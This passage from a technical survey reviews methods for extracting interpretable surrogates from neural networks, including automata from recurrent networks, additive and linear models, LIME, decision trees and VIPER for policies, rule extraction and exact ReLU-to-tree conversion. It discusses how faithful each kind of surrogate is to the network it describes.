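Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that the extracted states could be illusory. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they produce the same outputs for all future inputs, but a grid groups hidden states by how close together they are. In the toy network, 0.31 and 0.48 share a cell when $q = 4$, but after one more b the network accepts from 0.48 and still rejects from 0.31.

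The problem is worse when small differences between hidden states grow over time. Kolen built a network with three hidden units and started it from a thousand hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01. They all gave the same output at first. By the seventh step some were on each side of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region that the network's states occupy. A finer grid would only delay the split. Hidden states from a single cell end up in many different cells, so no transition table with one entry per cell and symbol can describe the network correctly. The method of Giles and colleagues would still return a deterministic automaton, because it follows only the first hidden state to reach each cell.

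Kolen's other argument concerns a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks the point at regular intervals and writes down r if it is on the right or l if it is on the left. The resulting runs of r's and l's differ in length by at most one. If the observer collects such runs from points moving at many different speeds, the runs can be of any length, and no finite automaton can recognise the resulting language, because matching the lengths requires unlimited counting. A context-free grammar, which is more powerful, can describe this language, but it is not enough if the observer divides the circle into three regions. The movement is the same in both cases, so the difference in complexity comes entirely from how the observer divides the circle.

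This second argument seems weaker as an objection to extracting automata from a single network, because the unlimited counting arises only when points with different speeds are pooled, and any one point produces at most a few distinct runs. The argument about growing differences applies directly to individual networks.

Kolen accepted one use of extraction, which is to train a network, extract an automaton and throw the network away. But he pointed out that efficient algorithms for learning regular languages already existed, so it was unclear why anyone would train a network first.

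### Networks with stable states

The main theoretical reply was Casey's *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996). Casey proved that if a network performs a finite-state computation robustly, so that small disturbances do not upset it, its hidden states must be organised like the states of the smallest DFA for that computation. The hidden states fall into separate regions, and each symbol maps one region into another.

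Stronger weights make the toy network robust:

$$\text{a: } s \to g(4 - 8s) \qquad \text{b: } s \to g(8s - 4)$$

If $s$ is at least 0.97 or at most 0.03, the next value is at least 0.977 or at most 0.023, whichever symbol comes next. Since $s$ starts at 1, it never leaves the first two ranges, and the network classifies strings of any length correctly. This remains true even if $s$ is disturbed by up to 0.007 at every step. The two-state automaton therefore accurately describes both the hidden states and the outputs.

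Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a simple procedure can build a stable second-order network from a given DFA. Das and Mozer made clustering part of training, so that discrete states could form as the network learned.

Noise is another reason to expect finite automata. Maass and Orponen showed in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce the power of discrete-time analog models to that of finite automata. Casey repaired an earlier proof of a similar result for recurrent networks in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). A network like Kolen's could not reliably use differences smaller than the noise.

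These results show that a faithful automaton exists if the network is robust, but not that a particular trained network is robust or that a particular grid will find the right automaton. With $q = 4$, the drifting toy network and the stable one yield the same two-state automaton, so we can't tell from the automaton which network produced it. Testing the networks on longer strings or repeating the extraction with a much finer grid would reveal the difference.

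### Jacobsson's review

Jacobsson considered Kolen's criticism justified but thought extraction was still worth pursuing. In practice, a network only processes a finite set of inputs, and some finite automaton can always describe its behaviour on them. The useful question is then how closely the automaton approximates the network. A failed extraction could also be informative. Blair and Pollack had proposed in 1997 that if the number of states keeps growing as the grid gets finer, the network's language is probably not regular.

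The review was less encouraging about how researchers had tested their methods. Jacobsson counted eight ways of dividing up the hidden states and found no study that compared them. No study had measured fidelity separately from accuracy, either. Most of the networks were small and did well on their tasks, so the two measures would have given almost the same results.

The method of Giles and colleagues was still the most popular, although it clearly scaled badly. With $q = 3$, 8 hidden units give 6,561 cells and 50 give about $7 \times 10^{23}$. The search visits only a small fraction of them, but it also slows down as the alphabet grows, and most experiments used only two symbols. Jacobsson remarked that if extraction had been really successful, it would have been among the first tools people used to analyse a new kind of recurrent network.

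Jacobsson recommended grouping hidden states by their effects on later behaviour instead of by distance, which is close to Kolen's definition of a state. The thesis presents a method of this kind, CrySSMEx, which assigns probabilities to transitions when the same state can lead to several others. Jacobsson found only one experimental comparison of extraction algorithms, by Vahed and Omlin. It favoured a method that ignored the hidden states and learned an automaton from inputs and outputs alone. Others later developed this approach with the L* learning algorithm and extended it to transformers.

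## Additive and linear surrogates, from 2006

Distillation returned in the mid-2000s as a way to save memory and computing time. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted devices as limited as hearing aids to have the accuracy of large ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models. Their method, model compression, trains a much smaller model to mimic the ensemble. The small model was usually about as accurate, but no easier to read. A readable surrogate has to be a simpler kind of model, and for tables of numerical data the simplest choices are linear and additive models.

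### What a teacher's outputs add to the labels

A teacher's output estimates the probability of an outcome, which a single label can't show. Suppose 70% of loan applicants with a certain profile repay. Each applicant's label is either "repaid" or "defaulted", and even an average over 100 applicants has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. A teacher that has learned the pattern outputs 0.7 for every such applicant, so the student can learn the rate from one example. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that, with several classes, the outputs also indicate which classes an image lies between.

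This advantage shrinks when the teacher is very confident. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that the outputs of a highly accurate and confident teacher begin to look like ordinary labels. One remedy is to raise the temperature, as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Another is to train on logits, the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities in its last step. With two classes, a single logit is enough, equal to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9. Ba and Caruana trained students this way in 2014, and *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) uses the same loss, the average squared difference between the student's logits and the teacher's.

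Hinton and colleagues also added a small term that rewards the student for predicting the true labels. A small student usually can't match the teacher exactly, and they found it helpful for the student to err towards the correct answer. This suits a student meant to replace the teacher but not one meant to explain it, so the additive surrogates below learn only from the teacher's outputs.

### Additive models

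An additive model has the form

$$s(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j) \in P} h_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $h_0$ is a constant, each $h_i$ is a curve for one input, and $P$ is a chosen set of pairs, often empty. To work out a prediction by hand, a reader finds each input's value on its curve and adds up the heights. A pair term needs a two-dimensional chart. If every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the model is linear.

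*Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) fits the curves by minimising the average squared difference between $s(x)$ and the network's output, or its logit if the network is a classifier. The curves are either splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces, or sums of small decision trees. To build the tree sums, the algorithm goes through the inputs in turn, each time adding a tree that uses only that input. Both versions need the network to label only one set of examples.

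To check that the curves describe the network and not just the data, the authors trained a larger and a smaller network on an artificial additive function. The larger network had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.14 and the smaller one 0.48. The surrogate's curves closely followed the true ones for the larger network but missed the details for the smaller one, which had missed them too. In another test, the authors added 1 to the number of bike rentals wherever humidity was between 55 and 65 and retrained the network. The surrogate's humidity curve rose by about 1 in that range.

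In a credit-scoring network, the curves also revealed an input with an unexpected effect, the number of months since the applicant last opened an account. Lenders expect the score to move in a fixed direction with each of 16 inputs, and only this input's curve did not. When the researchers varied it in queries to the network, the prediction did move the wrong way for 70% of applicants.

Additive surrogates lose much more predictive performance on some tasks than on others. The table compares how well the networks and their tree-based additive surrogates predict the true answers. AUC, given here in percent, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

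| Task | Measure | Network | Additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | RMSE (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Loan scores | RMSE (lower is better) | 1.91 | 2.35 |
| Telescope signals | AUC (higher is better) | 94.1 | 90.8 |
| Pneumonia risk | AUC (higher is better) | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Credit risk | AUC (higher is better) | 79.4 | 79.4 |

On pneumonia and credit risk, the surrogates were as accurate as the networks, and their predictions were close to the networks' predictions. They typically differed by 0.35 and 0.15 in the logit, which is at most about 9 and 4 percentage points of probability. On bike rentals the surrogate did badly because the effect of the hour depends on the day. Demand peaks at commuting times on working days and around midday at weekends, and no single curve for the hour can have both shapes. Adding pair terms cut the error from 0.98 to 0.60.

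### The product of two inputs

The simplest function that defeats an additive surrogate is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. Suppose that the inputs are independent and uniform on $[-1, 1]$. With independent inputs, the best curve for $x_1$ is the average output at each value of $x_1$, minus the overall average, which is zero here. That gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1 x_2 \mid x_1] = x_1\,\mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0$$

and the same holds for $x_2$. The best additive surrogate without pair terms is therefore zero everywhere, and its $R^2$ is zero. Its flat curves suggest that neither input matters, although together they determine the output completely. Tan and colleagues saw this happen when they added $x_1 x_2$ to their artificial function and the surrogate's curve for $x_2$ didn't change.

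Now suppose that $x_1 = x_2$ in all the data. The output is then $x_1^2$, which an additive surrogate can write as $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$. Its fidelity is perfect on any test set from the same source. When the inputs differ, however, its error is

$$\frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2}{2} - x_1 x_2 = \frac{(x_1 - x_2)^2}{2}$$

which is always greater than zero. At $(1, -1)$ the network gives −1 and the surrogate gives 1. The surrogate isn't even unique, because $x_1^2$ on its own fits the data equally well and gives $x_2$ no role at all.

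Other methods can produce quite different curves for the same network. Partial dependence sets $x_1$ to a fixed value in every row of the data, queries the network and averages the outputs. If the values of $x_2$ average zero, this gives a flat line for $x_1$, whereas distillation gives a U-shaped curve. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) compared four additive methods in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* and found that they represent the non-additive parts of a model differently.

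### Auditing a score without queries

Correlated inputs are a particular problem for outside auditors, who often can't query the model and must rely on existing records. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this situation. It needs a table of people with their risk scores, later outcomes, and at least some of the inputs. The auditor fits one additive model, called the mimic model, to the scores and another to the outcomes. Because both are sums of curves over the same inputs, the auditor can subtract each input's outcome curve from its score curve to see where the score assigns more risk than the outcomes justify.

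The first tests of the method used two scores whose workings were at least partly known. One was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model recovered those three numbers and gave zero to everything else. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police said 8 of the 16 inputs in their data, including race and sex, played no part in the score. The mimic model's curves for those 8 were flat, even though the outcome model used some of them.

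They then audited COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. The effect of earlier offences was similar in both models. But COMPAS appeared to underestimate the risk for white people and people aged 18 and 19, and to overestimate it for African Americans and women. The authors caution that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

These findings are less secure than those from the earlier tests because no mimic model came close to reproducing COMPAS. The RMSE was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, even with random forests, which are more flexible and much harder to read. Training on 3,000 more people lowered it only from 2.00 to 1.98, so a shortage of data was probably not the main cause. The authors suspected missing inputs and tested for them. If the score depends on a missing input that also helps to predict the outcome, the model of the score and the model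 of the outcome should tend to make larger errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores. If the missing inputs are more common in one group than another, the curves for race and sex will include part of their effect. Those curves may therefore show how scores differ between groups without showing how COMPAS calculates them.

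### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, avoided the difficulty of describing a whole model by explaining one prediction at a time. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), perturbs an input $x$ at random, queries the model on the results and fits a simple surrogate to the answers. It chooses the surrogate by solving

$$\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{g \in G}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

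Here $G$ is the set of surrogates allowed, usually linear models, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs with a nonzero coefficient. The loss $L$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ near $x$, and $\pi_x$ sets how much each perturbed input counts. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use

$$L = \sum_i \pi_x(x_i)\,\big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(x_i) = e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/\sigma^2}$$

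where $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. A perturbed input at distance $\sigma$ from $x$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance $2\sigma$ has a weight of 0.02.

A local surrogate works well on the product example. Near $(0.5, 0.8)$, its slopes are 0.8 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Near $(-0.5, 0.8)$, they are 0.8 and −0.5. Comparing the two explanations shows that the effect of $x_2$ depends on $x_1$.

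Surrogates can fit real networks much less closely. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used them to explain networks with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets, and measured the surrogates' $R^2$ on perturbed inputs. The average for linear surrogates ranged from 0.24 on handwritten digits to 0.89 on diabetes. When the researchers varied the number of layers, this average often fell below 0.2 once a network had three or more hidden layers. Neural decision trees, whose splits are gradual instead of yes-or-no, did better than linear surrogates on seven of the eight datasets. On California house prices, the trees scored 0.96, compared with 0.30 for linear surrogates. They are harder to read, though, because every leaf contributes to each prediction.

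The paper's conclusion that linear models are fundamentally incapable of approximating deep networks locally seems too strong, since a ReLU network is exactly linear in a small enough neighbourhood of almost any input. The fidelity scores were low because the neighbourhoods were too wide for these networks. Narrower neighbourhoods would raise fidelity, but each explanation would then apply to fewer inputs.

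Their results also show that an explanation can be stable without being faithful. On California house prices, linear surrogates from repeated runs were almost identical (average similarity 0.999) despite the $R^2$ of 0.30. The agreement between runs would have falsely reassured a practitioner who reran LIME to check the explanation.

### Linear surrogates for a whole network

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, preferred a global surrogate, partly because LIME relies on perturbed inputs that may look nothing like real ones. They cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who exploited this weakness to get innocuous explanations for models with racist or sexist behaviour. They studied a network that uses hospital discharge summaries to assign a probability to each of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes. For the surrogate, they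 fitted one linear model per code to the logarithms of the network's probabilities. Each linear model uses only the words in the summary and ignores their order.

On new summaries, the surrogate predicted which codes the network would assign with an average AUC of 0.980 across codes. On the true codes, its average AUC was 0.901, compared with 0.906 for the network and 0.596 for a linear model trained directly on those codes. The directly trained model probably scored lower because many codes are rare, so it had few positive examples of them, while the surrogate had a probability to learn from in every summary. However, of the eight codes that each model ranked highest, 48% of the surrogate's were correct, compared with 55% for the directly trained model and 70% for the network.

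Eshbaugh got the opposite result on insurance costs, where a linear surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 predicted the true costs worse than ordinary regression, with an $R^2$ lower by 0.11. That gap is surprisingly large. If both linear models are least-squares fits on the same data, it has to come from the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. The network's whole error is only 0.13 on the same scale, so about 85% of it would have to be linear, and a simple linear correction would raise the network's $R^2$ from 0.87 to about 0.98. Such accuracy is hard to believe for medical costs, so part of the gap may come from how the models were fitted or tested. Together, the two studies suggest that a linear surrogate can predict better or worse than a linear model trained on the data.

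Eshbaugh calls the $R^2$ between a network and its best linear surrogate the linearity score, and presents it as measuring how linear the network's behaviour is, not how useful the surrogate will be. The housing experiment supports this distinction. On homes in the richest tenth of areas, which the training data left out, the score stayed at about 0.65, but the network's error rose so much that the surrogate, previously the worse predictor, became the better one. A network with a low score can also still be readable. One trained on the function $x \sin x$ scored −0.01, but it has only one input, so a single curve would describe it completely.

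### Several linear models for one network

Linear surrogates can be far more accurate when the input space is divided into regions and each region gets its own linear model. In the product example with independent inputs, fitting a separate model to each quarter of the square, split where $x_1$ and $x_2$ change sign, gives an $R^2$ of 0.94. A ReLU network already divides its input space into regions where it is exactly linear, but there are usually far too many regions for a person to read through.

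*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) groups such regions into 10 to 150 larger ones, called regimes. It first distils the network into a student with a single wide hidden layer, which has fewer regions. It then records which hidden units are on for each input, clusters these patterns into regimes and fits a linear model in each. A prediction is a weighted average of the linear models, but one model usually gets nearly all the weight. A separate linear classifier, the gate, shows which inputs lead to which regime.

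| Dataset | Regimes | One linear model | REALM | Original network | Gate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (RMSE) | 50 | 203.5 | 142.3 | 89.5 | 0.988 |
| House prices (RMSE) | 150 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.515 | 0.738 |
| Forest cover (AUC) | 30 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

REALM is clearly more accurate than a single linear model but less accurate than the network. All the figures except the gate's compare predictions with the true answers, so they measure fidelity only indirectly. The gap between REALM's error and the network's on bike rentals implies that their predictions differ by at least 53 rentals (root mean square). REALM's linear models learn mainly from the true labels, and the regimes come from the student's hidden units, not the original network's. REALM is therefore better suited to replacing a network than to explaining one.

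Its readability is also limited. A person can follow one prediction by reading one linear model, but the house-price version has 150 linear models with 8 coefficients each. The gate's low score on that dataset means people often can't explain with a simple rule why a house belongs to one regime and not another.

### Sparse final layers

Most classifiers end in a linear layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features from the layer before. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) refits only this layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Each decision then depends on a few features, which people can inspect one by one. The paper reports experiments with human participants on predicting the model's behaviour, spotting spurious correlations and explaining misclassifications.

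This makes only the last step readable. The surrogate computes its features exactly as the original network does, so its earlier layers are mechanistically faithful but as opaque as before. If the features are polysemantic, even a short list of them can be hard to interpret.

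## Decision trees from deep networks and learned policies, from 2017

A decision tree can capture interactions between inputs without the extra terms that an additive surrogate needs, because the effect of each split depends on the splits above it. In 2017 researchers went back to extracting trees, now from networks with several layers and from policies trained to play games or balance a pole.

### Soft decision trees

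Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a teacher's outputs to help with the shortage of training examples at a tree's lower nodes. In their tree, node $i$ gives a probability of going right instead of a yes-or-no answer:

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $w_i$ is a learned filter with one weight per input, $b_i$ is a bias and $\beta$ controls how sharp the decision is. If the root sends an image right with probability 0.9 and the next node sends it right with probability 0.8, that path has a probability of 0.72. These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so training can adjust every node at once instead of choosing splits one by one.

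Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class. The tree's prediction comes from the leaf with the most probable path, so a reader only has to look at the filters along that path. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but then every prediction depends on every filter in the tree.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 trained on the true labels reached 94.45% accuracy. Training on a mixture of the labels and a network's outputs raised this to 96.76%, about halfway to the network's 99.21%. Training with a teacher closed less of the gap on a letter-recognition task, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.0% and the teacher, an ensemble of networks, scored 95.9%.

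The paper doesn't report fidelity, but the accuracies limit what it can be. On MNIST, the tree and the network must disagree on at least 2.45% of images (the difference between their accuracies) and at most 4.03% (the sum of their error rates). Fidelity is therefore between 96.0% and 97.6%, and the tree could share anywhere from none to all of the network's mistakes. On the letters, fidelity is at most 85.1%.

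Some of the filters are easy to understand. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one node receives images that are probably a 3 or an 8, and its filter detects the two strokes that would close a 3 into an 8. Frosst and Hinton meant the tree to replace the network, and wrote that the tree "works in a completely different way", so this filter doesn't show that the network distinguishes the two digits the same way.

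### Sampling new inputs for each split

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, kept ordinary yes-or-no tests on single inputs and made up for the shortage of data by querying the trained model. TREPAN had also used queries in the 1990s, but it largely ignored how inputs vary together. The newer algorithm first fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, describing it as several bell-shaped clusters. Inputs are independent within each cluster, but the clusters can have different centers, so the mixture captures some of the dependence between inputs.

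The tests on the way to a node restrict each input $x_i$ to a range from $s_i$ to $t_i$. To sample inputs that reach the node, the algorithm gives each cluster $j$ a new weight,

$$\tilde\phi_j = \phi_j \prod_i P_{ji}$$

where $\phi_j$ is the cluster's original weight and $P_{ji}$ is the probability that a draw from its bell curve for input $i$ lands between $s_i$ and $t_i$. It then picks a cluster in proportion to these weights and draws each input from the part of the bell curve inside its range. Suppose that two equally common clusters are centred at 0 and 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the path requires $x > 2$. The algorithm then draws from the second cluster 97.7% of the time. The obvious alternative, rejection sampling, draws from the whole distribution and throws away whatever misses the node. If one input in 1,000 reaches the node, 1,000 draws yield about one usable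 example.

After querying the network on the new inputs, the algorithm looks for the split that most reduces the Gini impurity,

$$H(C) = \Pr[C]\,\Big(1 - \sum_y \Pr[f(x) = y \mid C]^2\Big)$$

where $C$ stands for the conditions on the path. Take a node that receives 40% of inputs, half of which the network assigns to each class. Its impurity is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. A split into two equal branches, one with 90% of the first class and the other with 90% of the second, leaves a total of $0.4 \times 0.18 = 0.072$, a gain of 0.128. The algorithm always expands the leaf that offers the largest gain.

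The paper proves that, with enough samples per node, the extracted tree almost certainly agrees on nearly all inputs with the exact greedy tree, the tree of the same size that the procedure would build from unlimited samples. The proof assumes that the best split at each node is unique and that the input distribution is well behaved. It does not bound the difference between the exact greedy tree and the network. Suppose two inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the network answers "yes" when exactly one of them exceeds 0.5. Every first split leaves both branches evenly divided between "yes" and "no", so the gain is zero and the procedure stops with a single leaf, which matches the network half the time. A tree with four leaves would match it perfectly. The theorem does not cover this example, because the first splits are all tied, but the example shows that a greedy search can miss a good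 tree however many queries it makes.

The table compares the algorithm with CART, a standard tree learner, on five networks. The F1 score combines the share of the tree's positive predictions that match the network's with the share of the network's positive predictions that the tree reproduces.

| Task | Fidelity measure | New algorithm | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | F1 (higher is better) | 0.956 | 0.949 |
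| Skin disease | F1 (higher is better) | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | F1 (higher is better) | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 4.27 | 5.10 |

The new algorithm did better every time, usually by a small margin. Its tree for predicting student grades still typically differed from the network by about 2 points on a 20-point scale.

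Bastani and colleagues tested stability on a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicted diabetes risk, not on a neural network. They extracted ten trees from it and counted how often nodes in the same position had the same test. With 20,000 samples the share was 0.67, compared with 0.25 for an older method that uses rejection sampling. About a third of the nodes still varied from run to run, so a reader shouldn't attach much meaning to any single split.

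The study of human readers used the same forest and a policy for balancing a pole. The researchers asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions using either an extracted tree or a set of rules. The students did at least as well with the trees, and the advantage was statistically significant on diabetes. When asked which part of the model applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree, against 65% with the rule list. These scores measure how well people read the surrogate. The researchers separately checked four of the diabetes answers against the forest. All four held for the tree, and three held for the rules.

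Extracted trees can also help diagnose a network. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, a workshop version of the work, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained several networks to identify the origin of wines. Five had F1 scores of at least 0.955, and the rest scored at most 0.741. The trees from the weak networks almost always tested the wine's chloride content, while none of the trees from the strong networks did.

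### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

The workshop paper also shows that fidelity can be a poor predictor of performance when a model acts in an environment. Two trees copied a policy that earned a reward of 200 on cart-pole, a simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole. One tree chose the same action as the policy on 86.8% of test states and earned 190.0. The other agreed with the policy on 83.8% of test states but earned only 35.6.

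*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an extreme example of how a surrogate's agreement with the original policy can be a poor guide to its reward. A corridor has a prize behind a side door near its left end and a slightly smaller prize at its right end. The best policy walks left and goes through the door. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with this policy everywhere except at the door but wins nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but wins nearly as much as the best policy.

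Their method, VIPER, therefore weights each state by how much a wrong action could cost. It uses the network's estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network's policy afterwards. If $V(s)$ is the value of following the policy from the start, the weight is

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

When the pole is nearly upright, the best and worst pushes might have values of 100 and 99, which gives a weight of 1. When the pole is about to fall, the values might be 100 and 5, which gives a weight of 95.

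VIPER first records the states that the network visits and the actions it takes. It resamples these records in proportion to their weights and trains a tree on them with CART. It then runs the tree, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, adds these state-action pairs to the data and trains again. This loop trains the tree on situations that its own mistakes lead to. After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree. An earlier method, DAGGER, uses the same loop without the weights. The VIPER paper proves a bound on the lost reward for a related algorithm, but the proof doesn't cover decision trees.

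On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to get a perfect score, while DAGGER needed one with 7,967. VIPER's tree took the positions and motion of the ball and paddle as input, while the network took the screen image, so the two are very unlikely to have followed the same internal steps. On the harder task of making a simulated two-legged animal run, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly lower than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

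According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), tree policies extracted from a network perform poorly when the tree approximates the network badly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests. The researchers then used a solver, Z3, to check whether any starting position in the upper half of the screen could lead to a miss. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network didn't have this fault. After adding a node to the tree, they used Z3 to prove that the repaired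 tree never loses.

The other guarantees are narrower. For cart-pole, Z3 proved that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for ten time steps, assuming a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the network nor the extracted tree makes the cart and pole settle at rest, but another tree, which had learned from a classical controller instead of the network, was proved to do so. For Pong, computing how far a state could change before the tree chose a different action took under three seconds per state. The same check on a network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four states, and hit a one-hour limit on the fifth.

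All these proofs are about the tree and are useful to someone who deploys it. They would not carry over to the network even if the tree and the network had agreed in every test. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool with a similar limitation. The tool answers questions about a surrogate tree for tabular data, such as which values of one input lead to a given class when another is fixed. State et al. say that its answers apply to the original model only if the tree's fidelity is high.

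### Rules from every layer

The difficulty with decompositional methods for deep networks was instead the number of rules they can produce. Two of them, DeepRED and REM-D, start with rules about the last hidden layer and replace each condition with rules about the layer before, until only the inputs remain. If a rule has three conditions and each needs ten rules to replace it, combining them gives 1,000 rules, and the number multiplies again at the next layer.

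Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with ECLAIRE, a method that treats the hidden layers separately and can process them in parallel. For each layer, it learns rules that predict the network's answer from the activations, such as "if unit 3 is above 0.5 and unit 7 is below 0.2, then class A". For each of these rules, it marks the training examples that meet the whole condition, then learns replacement rules that predict the marks directly from the inputs. If a layer has ten rules and each needs ten replacements, the layer yields 100 rules. ECLAIRE pools the rules from all the layers and predicts the class with the most matching rules.

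The table also includes a simple baseline, in which the tree learner C5.0 sees only the inputs and the network's answers.

| Task | ECLAIRE: rules | Fidelity | C5.0: rules | Fidelity | REM-D: rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 87 | 91.4% | 1 | 53.0% | 3,337 | 88.2% |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 48 | 94.7% | 22 | 93.0% | 1,573 | 92.3% |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 30 | 89.4% | 13 | 89.3% | 71 | 89.4% |
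| Telescope signals | 396 | 87.4% | 58 | 85.4% | 3,617 | 81.1% |
| Particle detection | 1,485 | 94.6% | 151 | 94.1% | 1,183 | 87.3% |
| Letters | 1,219 | 55.7% | 468 | 60.3% | 13,144 | 4.0% |

ECLAIRE usually beats REM-D clearly, with far fewer rules on most tasks. Its advantage over the baseline is much less convincing. Greedy splitting fails on XOR with eight irrelevant inputs added. The hidden layers make a large difference there, probably because the network has already combined the two inputs that matter. On the next four tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity is at most 2 percentage points higher than the baseline's, and it uses two to ten times as many rules. On letters it does worse, although a version that also learns rules directly from the inputs reaches 64.7%. For tissue type, 91.3% of the tumours belong to one class, so always predicting that class would be more accurate than ECLAIRE's rules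 (88.9%).

ECLAIRE uses conditions on hidden units to find its rules, but this doesn't make the rules mechanistically faithful. It discards those conditions, and the final rules contain only conditions on inputs. The largest network in these tests had 248 hidden units, while a language model often has thousands in a single layer. None of the experiments with soft trees, VIPER or ECLAIRE tested extracting trees or rules from a language model.

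### Exact conversion

A tree can also reproduce a ReLU network exactly. Aytekin (2022) described such a conversion in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an exact tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network. Each node in the tree tests whether one unit is on. For a first-layer unit, this test is a linear inequality in the inputs. Once these tests have fixed which first-layer units are on, the second layer's sums are also linear in the inputs, so the tree can test each later layer in the same way. Each leaf holds a linear formula for the network's output.

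For the network $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$, the tree first tests whether $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and then whether $x_1 > x_2$. Its four leaves contain $2x_1 - 1$ if both units are on, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ if only the first is, $x_1 - x_2$ if only the second is, and 0 if neither is.

A network with 20 hidden units can have up to $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ patterns of units on and off, each with its own leaf. The maximum is much lower if all 20 units are in one layer and there are only two inputs. Each unit then divides the plane with a line, and 20 lines make at most $1 + 20 + 190 = 211$ regions. With ten inputs, the maximum is 616,666. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, used the same relationship in reverse to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves using only $M$ units.

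The exact tree has perfect fidelity on every input, and its tests follow the network's units, so it also resembles the network mechanistically. But it is usually no easier to read, because every test can involve all the inputs and the tree needs separate branches for what the network stores compactly. Methods that group linear regions into a few regimes produce shorter but inexact descriptions.

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, measured how large a single decision tree must be to match a random forest exactly. The thresholds in a forest's trees divide the input space into boxes, and the forest's prediction is the same everywhere inside a box. Their algorithm finds the smallest equivalent tree for a region by trying each way to cut it in two and reusing the solutions for the smaller parts. Across six datasets, forests of ten small trees averaged 51 leaves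 in total. The shallowest single trees that matched them exactly averaged 567 leaves, and the matching trees with the fewest possible leaves averaged 227.

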